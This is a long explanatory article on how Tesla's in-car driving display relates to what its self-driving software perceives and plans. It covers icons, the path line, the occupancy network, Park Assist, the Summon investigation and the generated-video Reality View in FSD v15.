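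Tesla could correct how freight trains appear on the display without changing perception. After an owner complained that the wagons of a passing train appeared as lorries, one of Musk's followers suggested drawing any large, lorry-like object on a railway track as a wagon. Musk called this a "fair point" and agreed that the problem needed fixing, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display*. With that rule, the display would show wagons even if the network still classified them as lorries.

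### What green found behind the icons

Green's extracted data lets readers compare some icons with the estimates behind them. To make the 2018 videos, he and another forum member, DamianXVI, used an Autopilot computer from eBay that turned out to be an unlocked developer version. They collected recordings from volunteers' cars and wrote their own software to draw Autopilot's estimates over the camera footage. Each object had a type, a percentage, an identification number and often a distance. Owners' screens at the time didn't show the percentages or identification numbers.

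In a drive through Paris, the software detected twenty pedestrians at once. It also labelled a construction machine as a truck, a container as a vehicle and a poster as a pedestrian, and it missed a real pedestrian in a reddish jacket. The false pedestrian was already in the software's list of objects, so the graphics had not created it. The missed pedestrian had no box, so no change to the drawing rule could have put him on the screen.

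These videos also gave an incomplete view of Autopilot's estimates. Green and DamianXVI did not understand all the values they had found, and green could only guess that the percentage was the software's confidence in an object's type. To avoid clutter, they also left out lane and direction information for objects more than 60 metres away.

In December 2020 green activated Augmented Vision, a developer mode that drew the software's detections over the live camera images on the car's own screen. The menu had separate switches for "Pretty", "Developer" and "Camera Image", according to Slashdot. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving’s cool augmented reality view previewed by noted hacker* pointed out that even the more detailed display Tesla had given its first FSD Beta testers showed only a fraction of what the software was processing.

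One figure in green's view was a 31% probability that the car was indoors. An engineer could watch that number rise as the car entered a garage. The icon display had no equivalent, and for ordinary objects it reduced similar probabilities to either an icon or an empty space.

Green asked why Tesla did not let owners turn the mode on. Electrek suggested that Tesla did not want to encourage people to watch the central screen while using Autopilot. Electrek thought the view could build confidence in the long term, but noted that overconfident drivers were already a problem.

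In 2021 green extracted the output of a network that estimated depth, which differed even more from the icons. He displayed it as a cloud of points in front of the car. Lambert, in *Hacker shows what Tesla Full Self-Driving’s vision depth perception neural net can see*, reported that this network ran live in cars testing FSD on city streets. It used only the main front camera, and its resolution was lower than in Tesla's own presentation. The network could estimate an object's depth without classifying it, so a fallen branch could appear in the cloud even if the software had no class for it and the display had no model to draw.

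## The drawn path and the map of occupied space

Tesla's software plans a course through traffic, which the display has shown as a line since 2018. Icons work badly for obstacles the software can't identify, so it also estimates which parts of the space around the car are occupied, whatever occupies them. Owners see little of this estimate on the road, but the display shows a version of it when they park.

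### From lane lines to a planned course

Tesla first drew a path for Navigate on Autopilot, a highway feature that arrived in late 2018. Engadget's review, *Tesla’s Navigate on Autopilot takes on LA’s insane freeways* (2018), describes how Autosteer's two blue lane lines merged into one aqua path that the car followed when the feature was on. Grey lines marked lane changes, according to the release notes in Electrek.

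A pair of blue lines shows only the lane the car is steering to stay in, while a single line shows the car's course, which may include an exit. When the car leaves the highway and goes back to plain Autosteer, a chime sounds and the blue lane lines return, according to Tesla's *Navigate on Autosteer*.

In FSD Beta, the line began to show speed as well as direction. Early testers saw it as a row of dots. According to Not a Tesla App, a teal dot meant the car planned to keep moving at that point, and a grey dot meant it would not accelerate there. From version 10.8, the line was continuous and blue. The car would accelerate along the darker part, and the faded part showed where it would stop. Version 10.11 also filled the lane with blue during a lane change.

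Until July 2022 the line might reach only a couple of car lengths ahead. Cristovao's *First images of FSD Beta 10.13 surface, revealing improved vehicle path* explains that this could confuse a driver when the car was about to leave the navigation route. At 50 km/h a car covers ten metres in about 0.7 seconds, so a line that short gave almost no warning. Version 10.13 extended the line about as far as the rest of the picture. If that was 60 metres, the driver could see about the next four seconds of the plan at the same speed.

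Version 10.69 added a marker for creeping, when the car moves forward slowly at a junction to see past an obstruction. Without it, a driver whose car was edging into a busy road could not tell whether it would stop after half a metre or pull out.

Tesla now describes the line on its support page simply as the driving path, and has told owners to look for it as a sign that FSD is active. The colour code above dates from 2022, so an owner with newer software should check that it matches the shading in her car before relying on it.

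Another set of lines appears during parking and shows where the wheels will go at the current steering angle. The lines move when the driver turns the steering wheel, because they follow the steering angle rather than a path the car has planned. According to Teslarati, the Cybertruck had them first, and Tesla added them to its other models with FSD 12.5.2 in 2024.

### Why the line wavers

The planner keeps revising its path. In a Tesla patent on Summon, the feature that drives an empty car to its owner, the software recalculates the path as the car moves and checks it for possible collisions, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Smart Summon Patent Describes How It Works*. A line that never changed would be a bad sign, because it would mean the path wasn't being updated with new information.

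The line can also swing when very little has changed. Suppose a Tesla comes up behind a stopped van on a narrow street, with a car approaching from the other direction. The planner scores each option and picks the one with the lowest score. Waiting scores 5.0 and passing scores 4.9, so the line curves around the van. A moment later, the software estimates that the oncoming car is slightly faster, the score for passing rises to 5.1, and the line moves back behind the van. These numbers are invented, but any planner that compares close alternatives can behave this way. Tesla could steady the line by switching paths only when the new one scores better by some margin, much as two cut-offs can steady an icon.

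Tesla has not explained whether its end-to-end software still compares separate candidate paths. Even if the software doesn't, the drawn line could waver. Human drivers sometimes wait behind a van and sometimes pass it, and a network that learned from both could shift between the two as the images change.

A small change in the planned direction moves the far end of the drawn path more than the near end. If the direction shifts by one degree, a straight line moves sideways by about 17 centimetres at ten metres and by about a metre at 60 metres. The far end of a long line may therefore sway while the car drives steadily. A swing close to the bonnet matters more, because the steering is about to follow it.

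### What the line adds to supervision

The line shows whether the car plans to stop for a red traffic light, since the light can appear on the screen even when the car won't stop. Under the 2022 colour code, a dark, unbroken line through the junction means the car is not planning to stop, and the driver can brake before it has done anything wrong. She can also see the line bend into a turning lane she doesn't want or towards a gap she thinks is too narrow.

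The line is only a plan, and the car may move differently because its steering and brakes take time to respond to commands. In version 10.69, Tesla began to account for steering delay separately from acceleration and braking delays, according to the notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes* (2022). Tesla wrote that the planned trajectory was now "a more accurate model of how the vehicle would drive".

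There is little evidence of individual cars leaving their drawn paths, partly because dashcams film the road and not the screen. In August 2026, a car on FSD v14.3.6 travelling at 110 km/h in Quebec tried to take an exit it had already passed, and the driver had to take over. Electrek reported that the screen still showed "Self-Driving" as the car pulled towards the shoulder. That label indicates what is steering, but not whether the car had left its plan or was following a bad one.

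A car can leave the navigation route while still following the drawn path. Tesla warns that Navigate on Autosteer may not attempt an exit even when the route requires it. If the blue line continues past the driver's exit, it still accurately shows where the car is heading.

The car can also follow a planned path into drivable space that doesn't exist. On a wet drive that InsideEVs reported, a Model 3 first displayed a warning that FSD was "degraded". Its screen then showed a nonexistent shoulder beside the road, and the car attempted a U-turn into it. A driver who checked only that the car was following its display would have missed the error. To catch it, she would have had to compare the display with the road, including the empty space as well as the objects.

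### Registering an obstacle without naming it

Software that works from a list of known objects may mistake anything missing from the list for open road. Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, explained how Tesla was dealing with this problem. Ashok Elluswamy, an Autopilot engineer who later became Tesla's vice president of AI, spoke at a workshop on autonomous driving. He played a recording of the driving visualization, then discussed the car's handling of general obstacles, which he said was "actually not shown" in it.

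Tesla had first labelled each pixel in the camera images as drivable or not. But the car has to move through three dimensions, and when the software converted the image into a map, a few pixels near the horizon could determine the labels for a large area of road. The labels also represented overhanging objects poorly. Estimating a depth for every pixel, as in the point cloud that green extracted in 2021, made straight walls look wavy at a distance and could smear the edge of a car into the background. Each camera also produced its own depth map, so the software still had to combine them.

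The occupancy network divides the space around the car into small volumes, called voxels, and estimates the probability that each one is filled. It combines the images from all eight cameras into a single map, in much the same way as the vector-space network that Karpathy described in 2021. It builds the map on a coarse grid to save computing time and then fills in the detail. Elluswamy said the network ran in less than 10 milliseconds, faster than the cameras delivered images.

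The network also compares several moments to estimate how each filled volume is moving, which Elluswamy called occupancy flow. If the software assumed that every filled volume stood still, a Tesla following a lorry on the highway would brake for the place where the lorry is now, even though the lorry will have left it by the time the Tesla arrives.

Tesla at first intended the network only for things like walls and trees, and left vehicles and pedestrians to another network. This division failed with a pickup truck that looked like a fence. The other network classified it as a truck while it was moving, but no longer classified it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. If the screen drew only what that network detected, the truck could disappear from it while still blocking the road. Tesla therefore put moving and stationary things in the same map.

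Tesla trained the network to recognize filled volumes partly by using recorded drives. It reconstructed scenes from the video of cars that had driven through them, using neural radiance fields, a technique that builds a 3D model able to reproduce the original images. Sun glare, dirt and raindrops on the glass could spoil these reconstructions, so Tesla also compared more abstract features that change less with the light.

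### An overturned trailer

The method helps with objects such as a trailer lying on its side across a highway. *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (Stephen, 2022) uses an overturned truck as an example of something a detector can miss because its training data did not include one. If the detector gave the trailer a probability of 0.34 of being a truck, 0.11 of being a bus and 0.06 of being a van, none of these would reach a cut-off of 0.50. The library of stock models also contains nothing that lies on its side, so no icon would appear.

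If the space is divided into cubes with half-metre sides, and the trailer is 12 metres long, 3 metres deep and 2.5 metres high as it lies, it fills 720 cubes. The cameras can see only the roughly 120 cubes on the side facing the Tesla, and the network has to infer the rest. The table compares one of the trailer's cubes with one from a lorry driving normally and one from empty road. All the numbers are invented.

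| Contents of the cube | Distance from the Tesla now | Probability filled | Estimated speed | Where the contents will be in two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the overturned trailer | 110 m | 0.96 | 0 m/s | 110 m |
| Part of a lorry driving ahead | 40 m | 0.97 | 22 m/s | 84 m |
| Air above clear road | 110 m | 0.04 | none | none |

At 25 metres a second (90 km/h), the Tesla will travel 50 metres in two seconds. It can safely drive through the place where the lorry is now, but it must stop before the trailer or go around it. The calculation does not require the system to identify the object as a trailer.

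The estimate has to come early because braking gently from that speed, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 104 metres. Elluswamy said that Teslas can brake at 10 or 11, which would stop the car in about 31 metres, but that the software should not brake that hard unnecessarily. If the network detects the trailer at 110 metres, the car can stop so gently that the passengers barely notice, but if it detects the trailer at 25 metres, even full braking won't stop the car in time.

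The method still needs a cut-off for treating a volume as filled, so it can miss a thin cable or stop for a cloud of steam. The type of object also matters, because a car should brake harder for a concrete block than for a plastic bag. Elluswamy said Tesla could attach classes to the filled volumes to help the car choose its response, but a wrong or missing class would no longer remove the obstacle from the map.

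By August 2022 the network was affecting how testers' cars drove. According to the 10.69 notes, the cars could now respond to "arbitrary low-speed moving volumes" and to shapes that a simple box represents badly, such as a truck with a ladder sticking out. Tesla also switched the network's input from single images to video to help it handle hidden objects.

Research outside Tesla has found a benefit too. *Scene as Occupancy* (Tong, 2023) introduced a test of occupancy methods built on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and reported that the methods reduced collisions in motion planning by 15% to 58%. Those figures come from research software and don't measure how many crashes the network prevents in a Tesla.

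### What owners got to see

The driving visualization showed very little of this map, and FSD Beta drew piles of debris in place of anything unidentified. Rodriguez Morrison, in *Tesla to add 3D terrain to visualizations*, reported that Musk had talked about finding a way to draw objects that the car detects without fully understanding them. Examples would be a newspaper vending machine or timber hanging out of a pickup. The difficulty is drawing them so that a person can understand them at a glance.

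Parking was an easier place to start, because the car moves slowly and the driver mostly needs to know how close things are. Tesla had stopped fitting ultrasonic sensors and needed the cameras to replace them. In March 2023, update 2023.6.9 introduced Tesla Vision Park Assist, which used the occupancy network to predict outlines of objects all around the car. Loveday (2023), in *Tesla Uses Vision For Park-Assist Distance Calculations, No Automation*, found that some owners were impressed and others said it needed more work.

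A 3D version followed in December. It showed the shape and proximity of nearby objects, barriers and vehicles, and painted road markings, according to Tessie's *Version 2023.44.30.3* (2023). Elluswamy called it an extension of the occupancy network with much higher resolution. He wrote that the vehicles on the screen were the network's live prediction of their shape, "not some fixed meshes", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla unveils new bird-eye view 3D reconstruction park assist*. At first, only cars without ultrasonic sensors received it.

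The parking view therefore resembles the software's estimate much more closely than an icon does. According to Not a Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's New High Fidelity Park Assist*, the system can define an object's outline even when it doesn't recognise the object. Errors also look different in the two views. If the software is unsure about a van, the van may turn into a lorry on the driving display, while in the parking view its side may bulge or a corner may be missing.

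To get smooth surfaces, Tesla replaced filled and empty cubes with what Elluswamy called a continuous distance field. Such a field gives the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. In the usual signed version, values are positive outside an object, negative inside it and zero at its surface. If two points are 20 centimetres apart and have values of +5 and −15 centimetres, the surface is 5 centimetres from the first point, whereas 20-centimetre cubes could only have placed it at one edge or the other.

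Elluswamy acknowledged that this was a first version. In posts that appear in Armstrong's *Tesla Autopilot Director Talks About the Future of High Fidelity Park Assist*, he wrote that later versions would match the camera images more accurately and keep better track of hidden obstacles. For example, a driver needs the system to remember a low post that drops below the cameras' view as the car approaches.

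The parking view can also omit objects by design. A Tesla patent application, *Enhanced User Interface Generation for Parking Based on Occupancy Machine Learning Models* (2025), describes a display that leaves out objects beyond certain distances or outside a range of heights. In one design, the network divides the surroundings into 72 slices of 5 degrees each and outputs whether each slice contains an object and how far away that object is. The application describes designs Tesla considered, which the cars it sells may not use.

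Red parts of the parking view are closer to the car and yellow parts are farther away. Tesla's instructions for the view are far more cautious than its engineer's description. Tesla's *Park Assist* warns that the feature does not detect children, pedestrians, cyclists, animals or moving objects, and that it may miss thin posts or anything lower than about 20 centimetres. Some of these limits may be left over from ultrasonic sensors, since the list also mentions sound-absorbing objects. Even so, a driver reversing out of a space should not take an empty parking view as evidence that no child is behind the car.

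### Gates, bollards and the Summon investigation

The most specific public record of the network's errors comes from car parks. In January 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating crashes involving Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car with a phone. By the time it closed the case in April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes but no injuries, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). The incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards.

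In one incident, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit. On 6 February 2025, Tesla sent out its "SDF 11.7 high fidelity occupancy network". SDF probably stands for signed distance field. In a table of updates published by NHTSA, Tesla wrote that the new model improved "precision/recall in general", most noticeably for moving gates.

Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real obstacles that it detects. Suppose a car park contains 100 obstacles and the network reports 95, of which 90 are real. Its recall is 90% and its precision is about 95%. The car might hit one of the ten obstacles the network missed, or stop for nothing at one of the five false detections. Tesla's table shows that there was room to reduce both kinds of error, but gives no figures for either.

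A further update in September 2025 let the car respond to occupied space that the software had identified as a gate, using detections from a separate object-detection network. (NHTSA's summary dates this change to 20 November, which Tesla's table gives as the date it entered production.) The occupancy network was meant to work without identifying objects, but Tesla added identification for gates, probably because a gate's arm can rise or fall within seconds, and knowing that the object is a gate helps the software anticipate the change in the space it fills.

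The investigation also gives some evidence of how people respond to what a screen shows them. Many incidents happened early in a session, when the app did not give the user a full view around the car. But in two crashes in snowy car parks, the app's camera stream showed snow covering the lens, and neither user stopped the car.

Tesla gave NHTSA a more detailed account of how it designs and tests Summon. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of that submission secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them and "nefarious actors" could smear the brand with them.

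## Reality View: generated video in place of icons

On 21 November 2026 Tesla began releasing FSD v15, which replaces the icons on the screen with video that a neural network generates as the car drives. The new display, called Reality View, shows the street from a virtual camera above the car, with buildings, trees, crossings and other traffic. According to 钛媒体's *四大工程秘密*, a Chinese account of the engineering, it even shows the coloured lights hung in roadside trees. 新智元's *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026) describes an owner who was amazed to see ocean waves.

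The icon display could leave out a gate simply because Tesla hadn't given it a model of one. Reality View has no library of models, so a missing object must have another explanation.

### What the first owners received

The first version, 15.0.1, came in update 2026.38.6.11. Reports differ on who received it. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) says that it went first to members of Tesla's Early Access Program. *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026) says that it also reached some ordinary customers, apparently only those in the US and Canada with a recent Model Y. Reality View requires Hardware 4, the successor to HW3, according to *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* (deCourville, 2026). Tesla also calls this computer AI4. Musk expects a wide release in December, in Tesla's annual holiday update. As of 5 December, there were no reports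 that the wide release had begun.

The virtual camera normally follows the car from above and behind. When the car reverses, the camera swings round to face the front of the car, then returns when the car moves forward again. A blue arrow over the road shows the planned lane or roundabout exit. Near the destination, pins mark empty parking spaces and show which one FSD has selected. The driver can fill the screen with Reality View or the map, or split it between them. A quiet mode shows only the speed and arrival time.

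Tesla promises in its release notes that drivers can "see and control what FSD is planning to do", but reports differ on how well the control works. 新智元 says that tapping another parking pin redirects the car immediately. Nedelea describes a drive in which the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt tapped another space and nothing happened. He had to switch to manual driving, select the space and turn FSD back on before the car parked there. Tesla has not explained how the touch controls work, so an owner who taps a new space should check that the car has changed its target.

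### From camera images to generated video

Early viewers guessed that Tesla had put a better game engine in the car. Musk replied on X that there was no game engine and described the method. The Taiwanese news report *不靠遊戲引擎 特斯拉車機即時生成路況* (陳, 2026) gives most of the details.

The process starts with Tesla's Universal Vision Encoder, a network that turns the camera images into features, long lists of numbers that represent what the images contain. It produces a new set 18 times a second. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and uses it in FSD, its Robotaxi service and its humanoid robot, Optimus. The company credits the encoder with a 25-fold improvement in how often drivers have to make critical interventions, but has not published the starting rate.

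The features then go to two networks. A driving model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) uses them to steer, accelerate and brake. A separate model with about 1 billion parameters uses them to generate the picture. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor* gives the same size for the picture model, but it also relies on Musk. Elluswamy had earlier put v15's network at about 10 billion parameters, according to IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). The encoder, whose size Tesla has not disclosed, might account for some of the difference.

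The picture model is a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise, or random variation in the pixels. It adds noise to the last picture it generated, then removes noise using the latest features to guide the result. If a cyclist has moved, the model keeps most of the street from the last picture and uses the features to put the cyclist in the new position. According to 钛媒体, if the model started from pure noise every time, it could draw the same street slightly differently in each picture, and the screen would flicker badly. Each run produces a clip of eight frames at the resolution of the car's screen.

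All this runs on half of one TRIP, Tesla's name for the part of the chip that speeds up neural networks. AI4 has two chips with three TRIPs each. TRIPs handle little besides 8-bit whole numbers, so the software needs 28 steps to compute softmax, a standard function in modern networks. Even so, Elluswamy said the new display needed less computation than the old one. This is plausible because the encoder already has to process the camera images for driving. Faisal reports that Tesla compared the new display with the old one's "separate model signals", so part of the saving may come from no longer producing a list of objects to draw.

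The cars' recordings contain no examples of the view from above, and Tesla has not explained how it taught the picture model to draw one. Musk linked the quality of the picture to a world model that Tesla has had since 2025 and uses to generate artificial training data. He called it nearly pixel-perfect. The world model is probably the neural world simulator that Elluswamy presented at a computer vision conference in October 2025. According to 钛媒体, Tesla trained the simulator in its data centres on video from its cars, which together drive the equivalent of 500 years every day.

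The simulator takes a driving action, such as a turn of the wheel, and generates the video that all eight cameras would then record. Tesla can connect it to the driving model and test the two in a loop, with the driving model choosing each action in response to the video generated from the last one. Tesla can also use it to simulate extreme accidents without putting a car on the road.

In the same talk, Elluswamy described a way to build a moving 3D scene from camera video in about 220 milliseconds. The method uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs. Software can redraw such a scene from a new angle, so Tesla could have used it to make overhead views for training, though the company has not said so. 钛媒体 describes the picture model as a distilled version of the simulator, meaning a small network trained to imitate the large one. Musk's remark is consistent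 with that but does not confirm it.

### How mean flow saves time

Musk called the picture model "conditional mean-flow". "Conditional" refers to the features that steer it. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, introduced mean flow.

The paper builds on flow matching, which treats generation as a path from pure noise at time 1 to a finished picture at time 0. A network learns the instantaneous velocity, v, or how fast and in what direction each pixel should be changing at a given moment. The velocity usually changes along the path, so the software has to take many small steps and run the network at each one.

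A mean-flow network learns the average velocity, u, between two times r and t. The average velocity multiplied by the time between them equals the total change in the picture:

(t − r) × u = the integral of v from r to t

To get from noise to a finished picture, the software subtracts u from the noise once.

Suppose one pixel starts at a brightness of 0.9 and should end at 0.2, and its velocity at time t is 1.4t, with t running from 1 down to 0. A single step at the starting velocity of 1.4 would take the pixel to −0.5, an impossible brightness. Ten smaller steps, each using the velocity at its start, would take it to 0.13, and a hundred to 0.193. The average velocity over the whole path is 0.7, and a single step at that velocity gives exactly 0.2.

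Calculating this average for every training example would be slow, because it would require the same long series of steps. The paper avoids this by differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to t, which gives:

u = v − (t − r) × du/dt

The network can learn from the right-hand side, which needs only the velocity at one moment and the rate at which the network's own estimate of the average is changing. In the pixel example, with r at 0, the average velocity up to time t is 0.7t, which changes at a rate of 0.7. At time 1, the formula gives 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, which matches the average velocity.

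*Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) puts the resulting speed-up at 10 to 100 times. A trained network only approximates the average, so a single step can still leave errors in a real picture. Tesla makes the task easier by starting from the previous picture, which is already close to the next one. The company has not disclosed how many steps its model takes.

### A picture from a fraction of a second ago

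The picture model produces one eight-frame clip for every four cycles of the encoder, which take 222 milliseconds at 18 cycles a second. The screen plays the clip at 36 frames a second, so it also lasts 222 milliseconds, and the next clip is ready just as it ends. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.1 metres during each clip.

The table shows how the clips would overlap if the model used only the features available when it started each one.

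| Time | The model generates | The screen plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 222 ms | Clip 2 | Clip 1 |
| 222 to 444 ms | Clip 3 | Clip 2 |
| 444 to 667 ms | Clip 4 | Clip 3 |

Suppose a ball rolls into the road and first affects the features at 10 milliseconds. The model has already started clip 2, so the ball cannot appear until clip 3, which the screen begins to play at 444 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car has travelled 6 metres by then. If the ball had arrived just before the model started clip 2, it would have appeared after about 222 milliseconds. The cameras, encoder and screen add further delays.

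These figures are inferred from Musk's numbers, since Tesla has not published a measured delay. But Musk acknowledged the delay was high and said Tesla could cut it by about 35% by feeding newer features into the model while it was generating a clip. That suggests the current version relies on older features. If the cut applied to the whole 222 to 444 milliseconds, the delay would fall to between 144 and 289 milliseconds.

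The driving model receives new features every 56 milliseconds and does not have to wait for the picture, so the car could start braking for the ball before the ball appeared on the screen. Merritt said that in a car park, his car braked for someone running across its path before he had seen them. A driver who waits for a pedestrian to appear on the screen before deciding whether to brake, as in the example of the man at the crossing, loses several metres she could have used to stop.

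### One network or two

Faisal reports that, according to Elluswamy, the end-to-end model that steers the car also renders the scene, whereas in Musk's account a separate network does the rendering.

Other reports quote a less specific description from Elluswamy, who described Reality View as end-to-end, with "pixels in, pixels out". That could equally mean a single network that produces both driving commands and pictures, or Musk's design, in which the encoder and picture model together turn camera pixels into screen pixels. Musk's account is the better guide until Tesla publishes a diagram or a technical paper, because he gave separate sizes for the driving and picture models and said where they divide.

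If the driving model drew the picture, a pedestrian on the screen would be good evidence that the model had detected him, although the car might still fail to yield. With separate driving and picture models, his appearance shows only that their shared features contained enough information for the picture model to draw him. The driving model could still give that information too little weight, and the picture model could fail to draw a pedestrian for whom the car was already braking.

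Musk's description supports only the conclusion that the network that generates the video and the one that drives the car start from the same features. They then do different jobs, since drawing a street well requires accurate brickwork, which driving doesn't. Some coverage goes further than this. 钛媒体 concludes that the puddles, potholes and obstacles on the screen are the ones the driving model has recognised, and 陳 likewise treats the picture as the result of the car's understanding of its surroundings.

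The blue arrow may come from a different source than the scenery. In Musk's design, the features reach the picture model before the driving model has chosen a course, so they can't include its final decision. Tesla must get the arrow and parking pins to the screen some other way, perhaps by drawing them over the finished video. If so, the arrow is better evidence of where the car is about to go than the street beneath it, which is evidence only of what the encoder picked up.

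### Mistakes that look like a real street

The most visible errors so far are in text. 钛媒体 reported that on the first press drives, grass, trees and reflections looked realistic, but lettering on road signs drifted and warped as the car approached. Parts of the picture also shimmered faintly, like early AI video. Small errors are more noticeable in text than in foliage because a misplaced stroke can turn one letter into another.

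In Musk's design, the driving model uses the encoder's features and never receives the generated picture, so a garbled speed limit on the screen does not show that the car has misread the sign.

Invented detail is harder to notice. Schock explains that generative AI fills gaps in the picture, and a view from above has many. It can include the roof of a parked van and the ground behind it, even when no camera on the car can see either. If a child were crouching behind the van, the old display would have shown the van and plain grey. Reality View has to fill that space, most likely with empty pavement and a convincing kerb and shadows, so the driver may think she has seen that nobody is there.

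This example is an inference from how generative models work. Nobody has published a test of how often Reality View adds objects that aren't there or leaves out ones that are. But Schock reports that some of the first drivers liked its view of the area behind the car so much that they considered the reversing camera almost unnecessary. Until someone has tested the generated view, their satisfaction is a poor reason to ignore the camera, which shows what is actually in front of its lens.

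Reality View may also remove some of the flicker that owners have learned to look for. With icons, a vehicle that looked almost as much like a bus as a lorry could switch between the two. The picture model starts from its previous picture, so if that showed a lorry and the new features fit a lorry and a bus almost equally well, the model is likely to keep drawing a lorry. The driver would see a steady, detailed lorry, although the encoder's output was just as ambiguous as before. A phantom pedestrian could persist in the same way, particularly where the cameras have a poor view.

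Tesla may be able to show drivers some of this uncertainty. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* derives a formula for estimating it from a one-step model, without generating many versions of a picture and comparing them. Tesla could in principle blur or tint the parts of the street where the estimated uncertainty is highest, though no report suggests that it does.

### Looking at the screen or the road

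DaSilva (2026) makes the main complaint in her headline, *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, and treats the feature as another of Tesla's party tricks. At 50 km/h, a driver who looks at the screen for one second travels 14 metres without watching the road. A moving, lifelike street might hold the driver's attention for longer than a few grey icons would, although nobody has measured whether it does.

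Nedelea argues for the display by pointing to Merritt's parking manoeuvre, where the graphics gave a much better idea of what was around the car and what it was about to do, including which space it had chosen. deCourville adds that the view can help a person find a parking space when driving manually, and understand how the car perceives its surroundings.

The case for Reality View is strongest in car parks. At 5 km/h, the car travels only 1.4 metres during a one-second glance, much of what matters is beside or behind it, and the driver cannot otherwise easily tell which space FSD has picked. On the open road, the generated scenery ahead shows her a slightly older version of what she can already see through the windscreen. The most useful addition there is probably the arrow, which she can read at a glance, but Tesla could have drawn it over the old icons.

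Early enthusiasm is also hard to interpret because v15 changed the driving as well as the display. In a test of about 25 minutes, Merritt found the car more cautious around pedestrians than it had been with v14. An owner who has the same experience may come to trust the picture because the car is driving better, even if she has never compared the picture with the car's behavior when it made a mistake.

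## Does the picture match what the car acts on?

The icons on a Tesla's screen once came from the same list of objects that the software used to plan its driving. Since version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in 2024, the car has not needed that list. The icons stayed on the screen until Reality View arrived, and owners could not tell by looking at them that their connection to the driving had changed.

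### From a list of objects to one network

In the older design, hand-written code planned the drive from the list of objects that the perception networks produced. It penalized possible paths for things like hard braking or passing close to a cyclist, then chose the path with the lowest total penalty. If a pedestrian was missing from the list, the screen couldn't show him and the planner couldn't brake for him, at least until the occupancy network gave the planner a second way to detect him.

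An owner could therefore treat the old display as a rough view of the information available to the planner. Both used the same list of objects, although the screen omitted some and the planner ignored others.

Version 12 of Full Self-Driving uses a single neural network for city driving, which turns camera video into steering, acceleration and braking. According to Tesla's release notes, the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Elluswamy (2025) told a computer vision workshop in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that the software "no longer is doing explicit perception" of things like vehicles and road boundaries in order to drive.

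One of his reasons was that programmers cannot write down everything people want from a driver. He showed a Tesla moving into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. If a rule had barred the car from that lane, it would have driven through the water. But a rule to avoid puddles could send it into traffic, so the right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the car can see.

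His other reason was that passing the list to the planner loses information, especially about uncertainty. If a perception network gives a confidence of 0.48 to a pedestrian behind a parked van, and the cut-off is 0.50, a planner working from the list receives no pedestrian and keeps its speed. An end-to-end network has no such cut-off between perception and planning, so the same weak evidence can slow the car a little.

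Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of input amounts to about two billion tokens, or small units of data, from which the network must produce roughly two, the next steering command and acceleration. A list of 50 objects with ten numbers each would have reduced all that input to 500 numbers. Removing this bottleneck probably helps the car, but it makes the display a poorer guide. When the car slows for the pedestrian at 0.48, the screen may show nothing that explains why.

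### What remains of the object list

Tesla can still get a list of objects out of the network. Elluswamy said that the same model can predict occupancy, other road users, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, and can answer questions in plain language. Engineers call these auxiliary or side outputs. But Elluswamy also said that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions".

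Side outputs do most of their work during training. In a simplified version of the arrangement, one part of the network, E, turns the camera images x into features. A second part, C, turns the features into driving actions, and a third, P, turns them into objects:

action = C(E(x))

objects = P(E(x))

Training adjusts all three parts to reduce a combined error:

total error = driving error + w × object error

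The number w sets how much the object error counts. Tesla has not published its formula, but this is a common way to train a network with side outputs. Both errors depend on E, so E has to produce features that work for both driving and recognizing objects. If E stops distinguishing pedestrians from signposts, the object error rises and training corrects E, even in clips where the confusion made no difference to the driving.

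Once the car is on the road, Tesla could remove the component that lists objects and the car would drive exactly the same way, because the component that controls the car uses the network's internal features and never receives that list.

The extra training helps because a network with two billion tokens of input can easily learn the wrong reason for an action. If trees happen to be swaying in many clips where a human driver brakes for another vehicle, the network might learn to brake for moving branches. Training it to identify the vehicle as well encourages it to connect the braking with the vehicle.

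In February, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) described this arrangement more directly. Elluswamy called the network's estimates of where vehicles are and how they will move a kind of geometric reasoning, which Tesla can attach during training and detach when the car is driving, keeping it only for debugging. He said Tesla's reconstructed 3D scenes come from the same network that produces the driving commands, so engineers can use them to inspect how the network represents the car's surroundings.

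In another talk with the same title in June 2026, Elluswamy compared the outputs for vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries to reasoning traces, the working that a language model writes out before its answer. If a Tesla parked too close to a white car, for instance, engineers could use them to check whether it had misjudged the shape of the space. He also said that these traces "help produce the correct action", which sounds as if the driving depends on them. But his statement could also be true if the car never uses the outputs themselves, because under the formula above they improve the features during training.

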